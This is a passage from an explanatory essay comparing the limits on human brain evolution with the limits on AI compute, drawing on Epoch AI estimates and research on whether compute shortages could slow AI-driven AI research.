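Relative brain size also rose with group size (a correlation of 0.61). Dunbar argues that primates in dangerous, open places live in larger groups for protection, and that keeping a large group together takes a larger brain. In this account, the benefit of a larger brain comes from group life, but energy still limits brain size, though a larger body and a diet with more fruit help ease that limit.

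A statistical test of six possible causal orders supported only one, in which group size affects brain size and brain size affects body size. That seems to conflict with bodies growing first. Dunbar answers that the need for a larger brain favours a larger body, which can evolve more quickly. The test supports this only weakly, because its *p* value of 0.028 is the best of six, and correlations between living species can't establish what changed first. Larger brains may have evolved for other reasons and then made larger groups possible.

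Fossils give a rough order of events for hominins. Dunbar finds that australopithecines had about the brain size expected from the primate pattern. From about 2.5 million years ago, brain size increased steeply without a matching increase in body size, as early *Homo* moved into more open country. Dunbar puts the shift to a diet richer in meat at about 2.0 million years ago, which would mean the need for larger brains came before the extra energy. But other evidence dates meat-eating to 2.5 million years ago or earlier, so it's uncertain which came first.

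The earlier finding that diet, not social life, predicts primate brain size is a problem for this account. Dunbar replies that such studies test what limits brain size, not what selects for it. The distinction is sound, since a fruit diet could make a large brain easier to fuel while group life made it more useful. But fruit is also hard to find, so the link with diet could exist because a large brain helps in finding fruit, rather than because fruit makes the brain easier to fuel.

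Dunbar disagrees with González-Forero and Gardner about social life partly because they mean different things by it. In the 2018 model, partners help each other get food, and a female's chance of survival is the same however large her group is. The model therefore can't include protection from predators, the benefit Dunbar considers most important. It also leaves out the work of keeping track of relationships. It counts against the idea that shared foraging or competition for food enlarged the brain, but it doesn't test Dunbar's explanation.

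### Brain tissue that uses less energy

Neurons that use less energy can't explain most of the growth of the human brain, but they could have freed up energy for some of it. Ants provide direct evidence that evolution can lower the energy use of brain tissue. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) measured the metabolic rates of intact brains removed from workers of 11 seed-eating species. The brains of species on more recently evolved branches of the family tree used less energy per gram.

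The brain used 38% of resting metabolism in the species with the smallest workers and 6% in those with the largest. Larger workers had larger brains, but total brain energy use rose only up to a brain mass of about 0.15 mg and then fell slightly. In the simple formula, neurons that use less energy likewise allow a larger brain on the same energy. The 38% figure also suggests that the brain's share of resting metabolism has no universal limit near the one-fifth found in humans.

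However, workers of the more recent species also tend to be larger, and their whole bodies use less energy per gram, so the saving may not be specific to the brain. Perl and colleagues also did not test what the ants could do, so the brains may use less energy because they are less active, which would not be an efficiency gain. A brain could also use more energy because it is more active, which may be why the mice bred for high BMR learned better without having larger brains.

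The evidence for the human brain concerns one type of cell, the fast-spiking neuron. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the cells differ between humans and rodents. Fast-spiking neurons inhibit other neurons and coordinate the timing of their activity, and they use a lot of energy because they fire so often. Each time a cell fires, charged atoms (ions) flow across its membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back.

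Human fast-spiking neurons have a higher electrical resistance. Since

voltage change = current × resistance

a cell with twice the resistance needs only half the current for the same steady change in voltage, and has fewer ions to pump back. Higher resistance also makes a cell respond more slowly. Human cells seem to compensate with extra ion channels in the cell body that speed up the response. They have fewer branches on the fibres that receive signals, which leaves less membrane to maintain. They also lack a potassium channel that makes rodent cells harder to trigger. About 60–80% of these cells in humans have at least some myelin, a fatty insulation, on their output fibres, compared with 25–40% in mice. Insulation makes signals faster and reduces the energy each one needs.

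Szegedi and colleagues mostly infer the energy savings from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour, because few experiments have measured them. Comparing humans with rodents also can't show whether the changes happened in the human lineage or much earlier in primates. Human neurons of this type are larger and send signals further, which by itself would raise their energy use. Average energy use per neuron hardly differs between mice and people, so these savings may have kept it from rising as brains grew, instead of lowering it.

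### Birth, heat, childhood and wiring

A larger newborn head may not fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. But this limits the brain at birth more than the adult brain, because human brains keep growing for years. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite older studies in which children reach at least 90% of adult brain size by age five to seven, and newer scans in which brain size peaks at about 12. In their model, the adult brain more than doubles in size even though newborn brain size stays the same. The birth canal could still have made brain growth more demanding by pushing more of it into childhood.

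Heat could also have limited brain size, because nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat. De Sousa and colleagues describe the "radiator" theory, according to which changes in the veins of early hominin skulls helped cool the brain. The same blood also supplies oxygen and glucose, so greater blood flow doesn't show that cooling was the problem. At a typical flow of 750 mL a minute, a 20 W brain warms its blood by less than half a degree Celsius, so the more likely danger is that the whole body overheats during exercise in a hot climate.

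A long childhood has drawbacks that extra food can't fully remove. McElreath points out that slow growth keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. If 2% of children died each year, delaying adulthood by five years would mean that about 10% fewer reached it. Chimpanzees reach adult brain size between the ages of two and five, so the human delay is substantial. Humans today grow up this slowly and still survive as a species, but how much the delay held back earlier hominins depends on death rates that fossils don't record well.

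Larger brains also have a wiring problem, which Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes. Signals have further to travel, and the fibres that carry them (axons) must be thicker to carry them faster. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. To keep the delay the same over twice the distance, an axon must be four times as wide. It then uses four times the energy per millimetre over twice the length, or eight times as much in total. Delay and energy are therefore partly the same limit, because an animal can reduce one by accepting more of the other.

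Shrinking the neurons would shorten the distances, but it would also cause more false signals. The ion channels that produce electrical signals sometimes open by accident, and a very thin axon has so few channels that one opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second already, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who helped calculate this, expects diminishing returns from larger brains but doubts that there is any hard limit.

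Primates have partly avoided the problem because most of their cortical neurons are only slightly larger in species with bigger brains. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, but in rodents it rises by only 60%. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kg. Elephants and whales show that brains much larger than ours can work, but their neurons are larger and further apart, and no mammal on record has more cortical neurons than our 16 billion.

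## What limits the compute available for AI?

AI developers, their suppliers and their lenders publish enough figures for outsiders to estimate a compute budget, whereas nobody can measure the energy budget of *Homo erectus* directly. The largest developers' compute budgets have roughly quadrupled each year, so the assumption of a fixed budget fits AI even worse than it fits human evolution. Despite this growth, developers in late 2026 want more compute than they can get.

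### How much compute do the largest developers have?

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It counts compute in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

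| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's growth is the easiest to follow because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its chips use. The chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) when 2023 ended, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW a year after that. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical power over those two years, about 17-fold compared with nine- or tenfold, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

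Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Part of this growth has come from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so they can outbid other users for it. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was growing around fourfold a year, while the world's total grew about 2.6-fold in the most recent year. If both growth rates held, a group of developers that started with a quarter of the total would be using all of it in a little over three years. After that, the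 group's compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

### Chips

Chips are probably the tightest limit at present, followed closely by sites with enough electricity. Money limits the largest developers less, at least for now. Researchers mostly have to rely on growth rates to judge whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit. A count of chips that lack power, and of powered buildings that lack chips, would be better evidence.

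The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100 chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

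Manufacturers are making more chips and better ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

Counting operations also understates the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory and exchange data with one another. Newer chips have improved especially quickly at moving this data. Allowing for memory and the connections between chips, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic alone had grown 2.6-fold.

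In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. A shortage of electricity could also cause the gap in tokens, so the gap alone doesn't show that chips are the limit. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarises the remarks of an analyst named Patel, who expects processors and fast memory to hold AI back and thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble. This is a second-hand account of one analyst's forecast, so it adds only a little to the evidence that chips are the limit.

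### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In mid-2026 the largest known data centre was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimated its power at about 1.1 GW, its computing capacity at about 700,000 H100 equivalents and its cost at about $35 billion. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it.

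The electrical capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. Capacity has thus grown about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.3-fold, so computing power per watt at the record sites has been rising by roughly 40% a year. If that continued, a developer with no extra electricity could still double its computing power in about two years by replacing its chips.

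Slow growth in energy capacity limits AI compute only if there is no capacity to spare. According to a Stanford course page, energy is the binding constraint because, in the page's model, energy capacity grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%, but those growth rates don't show whether there is spare capacity. AI can also take a larger share of existing electricity. OpenAI could hardly have tripled its power use two years in a row if it had been limited to 15% growth.

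The evidence for a shortage of suitable sites is stronger. A data centre needs a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder who can deliver on time, and few places have all of these. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers for its latest expansion because building them in parallel is faster than waiting for one company to find and develop them all. Electricity therefore seems to limit how quickly new capacity opens more than how much can eventually be built. Even so, some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to working data centres in under two years.

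### Money

Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly that much. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the borrowing works.

A specially created company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of this protected debt and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last. Five other companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to provide buildings with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

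Together these debts come to about $45 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic didn't need that much cash, because investors accepted its future payments as security. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limiting factor in the near term. The best support for that conclusion is the $4.5 billion that investors lent Anthropic without Broadcom's guarantee. But most of the money depended on guarantees from two much larger companies that profit from the project, and there may not be many more such guarantors.

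The Information argues the opposite, that capital has become the primary bottleneck. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as estimating that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. It also cites a projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which would require almost $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that buy chips and rent them out. Raising money may well be the main difficulty for such companies, even if it isn't for Anthropic.

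Money could also become the tightest limit for the largest developers within a few years. Anthropic now spends on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If that continued to quadruple annually, it would exceed $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029, or about a twelfth of the current US economy. Lenders would have to expect revenues of a similar size. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so even these companies would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

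### How do developers divide their compute?

The final training runs that produce a developer's models take a fairly small share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments rather than final runs, and that other developers show the same pattern.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for customers. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that serving customers accounted for less than a third of that cost.

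Anthropic has also begun to publish a breakdown of its research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that during one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and AI-led research used about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures regularly so that the public can follow how fast AI is developing.

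### Comparing training with inference

A rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a model with *P* parameters (another name for its weights) on *D* tokens of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D* operations

Running a model with *P* parameters on one token takes about 2 × *P* operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes three times as many operations per token, because the software must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

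Take a model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training text. Training it takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

and each token it generates takes 2 × 10^11. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training after

(6 × 10^24) / (2 × 10^11) = 3 × 10^13 tokens

which is three times the number of training tokens. The number of parameters cancels out, so this ratio is the same for a model of any size. If a billion people each used 1,000 tokens a day, inference would overtake training in 30 days. If the model generated ten times as much intermediate working before each answer, it would take three days.

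The rule needs some adjustment for real models. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and *P* then counts only those parameters. Very long documents require extra operations. Inference also tends to use chips less efficiently than training, because the processors spend more of their time waiting for data from memory, so the same number of operations can take more chip time.

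A developer that expects heavy use can save compute by training a smaller model for longer. Halving *P* and doubling *D* leaves the training compute unchanged but halves the compute for each token generated. Including training, generating 3 × 10^14 tokens would take 6.6 × 10^25 operations with the original model and 3.6 × 10^25 with the smaller one, a saving of 45%. The smaller model may be slightly less capable.

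### Does serving customers crowd out research?

Over weeks or months, R&D and serving customers do compete for compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was falling behind demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. Most of Anthropic's compute went to R&D in the same half-year, so the company could presumably have served more of those customers by running fewer experiments. Axios also explains that developers run short because they often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and buying too much is expensive.

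Over periods of a year or more, growth in total compute has so far outweighed this competition. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell to about half in 2025, but the amount R&D used still grew because OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year. Even if R&D had taken all of the compute in 2024, half of a total four times as large would be twice as much.

Competition for compute would become more serious if the total stopped growing or if someone restricted how developers could use it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development through such restrictions, without requiring developers to give up any chips. In their illustration, a slowdown reduces the share of a developer's compute used for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. By contrast, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much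 of Anthropic's acceleration* that developers have a reason to move more compute into R&D when AI speeds up their researchers.

### How fast does algorithmic progress reduce the need for compute?

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need to compare the compute used to train equally capable models from different years. Measuring ability is the hard part, because most AI tests become too easy within months or years. As a result, there are often few useful test results for both an old model and a new one.

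Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and tests on one scale. In outline, their statistical model assumes that

expected score = *S*(slope × (ability of the model − difficulty of the test))

where *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results link the two tests, so A and C can be compared as well. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

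The estimate depends on which models are compared. If one developer uses an unusually large amount of compute to make up for poor methods, a competitor that later matches its model with ordinary methods will appear to have made a great advance.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates are right, the two kinds of progress together equal a thirtyfold increase in compute each year, with algorithms contributing slightly more than half on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms.

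### Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that suggest algorithms matter even more. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable models in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

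Anthropic has far more compute than such runs need. If its 1.19 million H100 equivalents worked at 40% of their full speed, they would carry out about 4.8 × 10^20 operations a second and reach 10^26 in two and a half days. Ten such runs a year would take less than a month of that capacity. A shortage of compute limits how many experiments the company can try before a run and how many customers it can serve afterwards.

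The disclosure covers only "most" models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another forum post, points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. The count can also omit compute spent on other models. A small model trained partly on a large model's output benefits from the large model's training, but the small model's total may not include that compute.

Kaplan's figures also show why it matters how researchers measure ability. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text and measure its errors as a number called loss. They then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of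 ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect these improvements, but Ho and colleagues' method would detect them because it uses test results.

Some laws define advanced AI by the compute used to train it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

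### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The simple budget formula treats the size of the budget and the efficiency of the methods as separate quantities. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the two are linked, because many improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models, they found less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

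Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts might give only a 1.1-fold efficiency gain in a run of 10^20 operations, but a fourfold gain in a run of 10^25. A developer limited to the smaller runs would measure almost no progress from the same method. A larger budget would make the method more efficient without anyone improving it, so raising *B* in the formula would also lower *c*.

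The switch to the transformer happened once, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of many other innovations hardly changed with scale. Recent progress may therefore depend less on scale than progress since 2012 as a whole. But an estimate of progress still needs to specify the size of the training run, because a sixfold annual gain among leading models doesn't mean that someone training a small model gains as much.

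Finding better methods also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, quadrupling each year, so a leading developer could run more such projects every year. If a developer's compute stopped growing, the number of these projects it could run would halve each year, and it would have to rely increasingly on ideas that take little compute to test.

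## Can a shortage of compute hold back AI that improves AI?

If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, developers will no longer be limited by how many people they have to devise and program new methods. They will still need chips to test those methods. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research, even if developers got no more chips. Others expect a shortage of compute for experiments to prevent it. The two groups disagree about how far more or better thinking can replace experiments.

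### How easily can labour replace compute?

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. If *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour and *F* is the amount of research that results, a common form is

*F* = (*a* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *a* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and *r* determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). Economists call the inputs complements when this elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

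Take *K* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, and let AI raise labour from 1 to 100. If the elasticity is 0.5, then *r* = −1 and

*F* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

If the elasticity is 2, then *r* = 0.5 and

*F* = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30

The table gives research output for other amounts of labour, with compute still at 1.

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
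| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, however much labour is added. The height of that ceiling depends heavily on how far below 1 the elasticity is. If the ceiling allowed research to go 16 times as fast, a developer who reached it would hardly seem held back.

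The ceilings also depend on *a*, the weight of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is therefore about two thirds, the ceilings fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5. They would still rise in proportion to *K*, so this kind of bottleneck matters most if compute stops growing, and compute is still growing.

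### When does faster research become an explosion?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined the production function with a rule for how algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = constant × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms. The exponent φ describes how past improvements affect the search for new ones, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*.

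If the elasticity is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ is more than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, *F* eventually stops rising, and growth explodes only when φ alone is more than 1. They find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause explosive growth without AI.

A ceiling on research output therefore rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but not a large one-off speed-up. With an elasticity of 0.8, research could still become many times faster before progress slowed again.

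### Two estimates with opposite answers

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of people and chips for its research, then

ln(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

A company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a rise of about 28% in compute per employee.

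This calculation treats an operation as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest size, experiments must grow as the models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted compute in "frontier experiments", dividing research compute by the compute used for training. Operations became much cheaper over the period, but these experiments grew so much that the price of each one rose faster than wages. When training compute is added to the equation to account for this, the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

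The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this holds the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, where it cancels out of the estimate. The −0.10 therefore reflects only that, at a given level of training compute, companies had about 0.1% more staff for each 1% rise in relative wages, which is very little evidence about what researchers would do with more or fewer experiments.

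The estimate of 2.58 has a different weakness. Compute per employee rose along with relative wages over the decade, but companies had other reasons to buy chips, such as evidence that larger models worked better. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The higher estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all these checks as similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and labour complements. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because with *a* = 0.5 the ceiling would still be about 300 times the starting output.

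### Would compute become a bottleneck early?

In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that compute would not hold back AI-driven research in its early stages, even if it did so later. The table shows how that could happen. Doubling labour raises output by 33% to 46%, depending on the elasticity, so how well labour replaces compute matters little at first. At an elasticity of 0.8, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output to only a third of its ceiling.

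AI researchers might also get more out of each chip. Whitfill and Wu, who cite Davidson for a summary of the debate, write that researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully, or run small experiments and extrapolate to large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same compute can run a thousand times as many tests. In their calculations, Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at getting more out of each chip. If it is better, smarter labour in effect increases *K*, which raises the ceiling.

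The strongest reply is that the early period could be very short. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour produces 91% of the maximum output, and AI that could fully replace researchers might supply that much labour almost at once. Davidson's conclusion is safe only if the elasticity is close to 1 or higher, or if AI quickly learns to do more with each experiment.

Extrapolating from small experiments also has limits. A small test would have understated the transformer's advantage, which grew with the size of the training run. Time is another constraint, because a developer with enough chips can run a thousand experiments at once but must wait for one to finish before using its result to design the next.

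AI researchers also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a developer's total compute stopped growing, it couldn't give more chips to AI researchers without taking them from experiments. *K* would fall as *L* rose, and the table's assumption of constant compute would be too optimistic. More efficient models would reduce this conflict, because each AI researcher would need fewer chips.

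### Doing the same tasks with less compute, and doing new ones

Labour may also stay scarce for longer than the production function suggests, because AI can do some research tasks but not others. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

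Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and it includes doing those tasks better.

If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed the human level by more than a factor of

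(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, this factor is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. Making AI able to do more tasks without making it more efficient also fails, because a fixed stock of chips is then split among more and more tasks.

An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With growth measured as a continuous yearly rate, the two conditions are

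growth of efficiency / growth of research input > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input] > 1

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research input, measured by staff numbers, at 0.86. The first ratio, efficiency growth divided by input growth, is therefore 1.07, just above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability using the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend due to growing compute, which gives a second ratio of 3.45.

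Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Capability and efficiency were both fast enough in 49% of them, capability alone in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not a forecast. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which makes that finding firmer.

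The rate of efficiency progress matters most, and published estimates of it differ more than tenfold. Tadepalli uses estimates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The sixfold yearly fall in training compute described earlier corresponds to a rate of 1.79, which would double the first ratio. But that figure is for training new models, whereas Tadepalli needs the cost of running them on a fixed set of tasks.

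The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage would prevent an explosion. The omission probably also makes the first ratio too high. Past progress came from more experiments as well as more staff, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that compute for experiments has grown about threefold a year. If staff and experiments count equally, research input grew at about 0.98 a year instead of 0.86, and the ratio falls to 0.94, just below the threshold.

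### Can better judgment replace experiments?

One way to test whether thinking can replace experiments is to keep compute fixed and change who designs the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. A person or an AI model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI model always wrote the code and ran the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

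The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. They then measured how much compute a model needed for a given score:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it matched the best experts' results in less than half the computing time. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

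This is good evidence that better judgment can save compute on small problems. But we can't work out the elasticity from it, because the multiplier acts like an increase in *K*. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a multiplier of 2.3, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 2 to 4.6, but adding researchers of the same quality would still do little. Raising the ceiling further would take even better judgment or more chips.

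Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to measuring substitution when they varied how much one model, Claude Opus 5.0, thought between experiments. More thinking went with a higher multiplier. Making the model think longer than at its highest standard setting raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost of a run by 53%. However, the 95% interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

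Researchers can save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap only around 2030, so this way of saving compute seems to be improving slowly.

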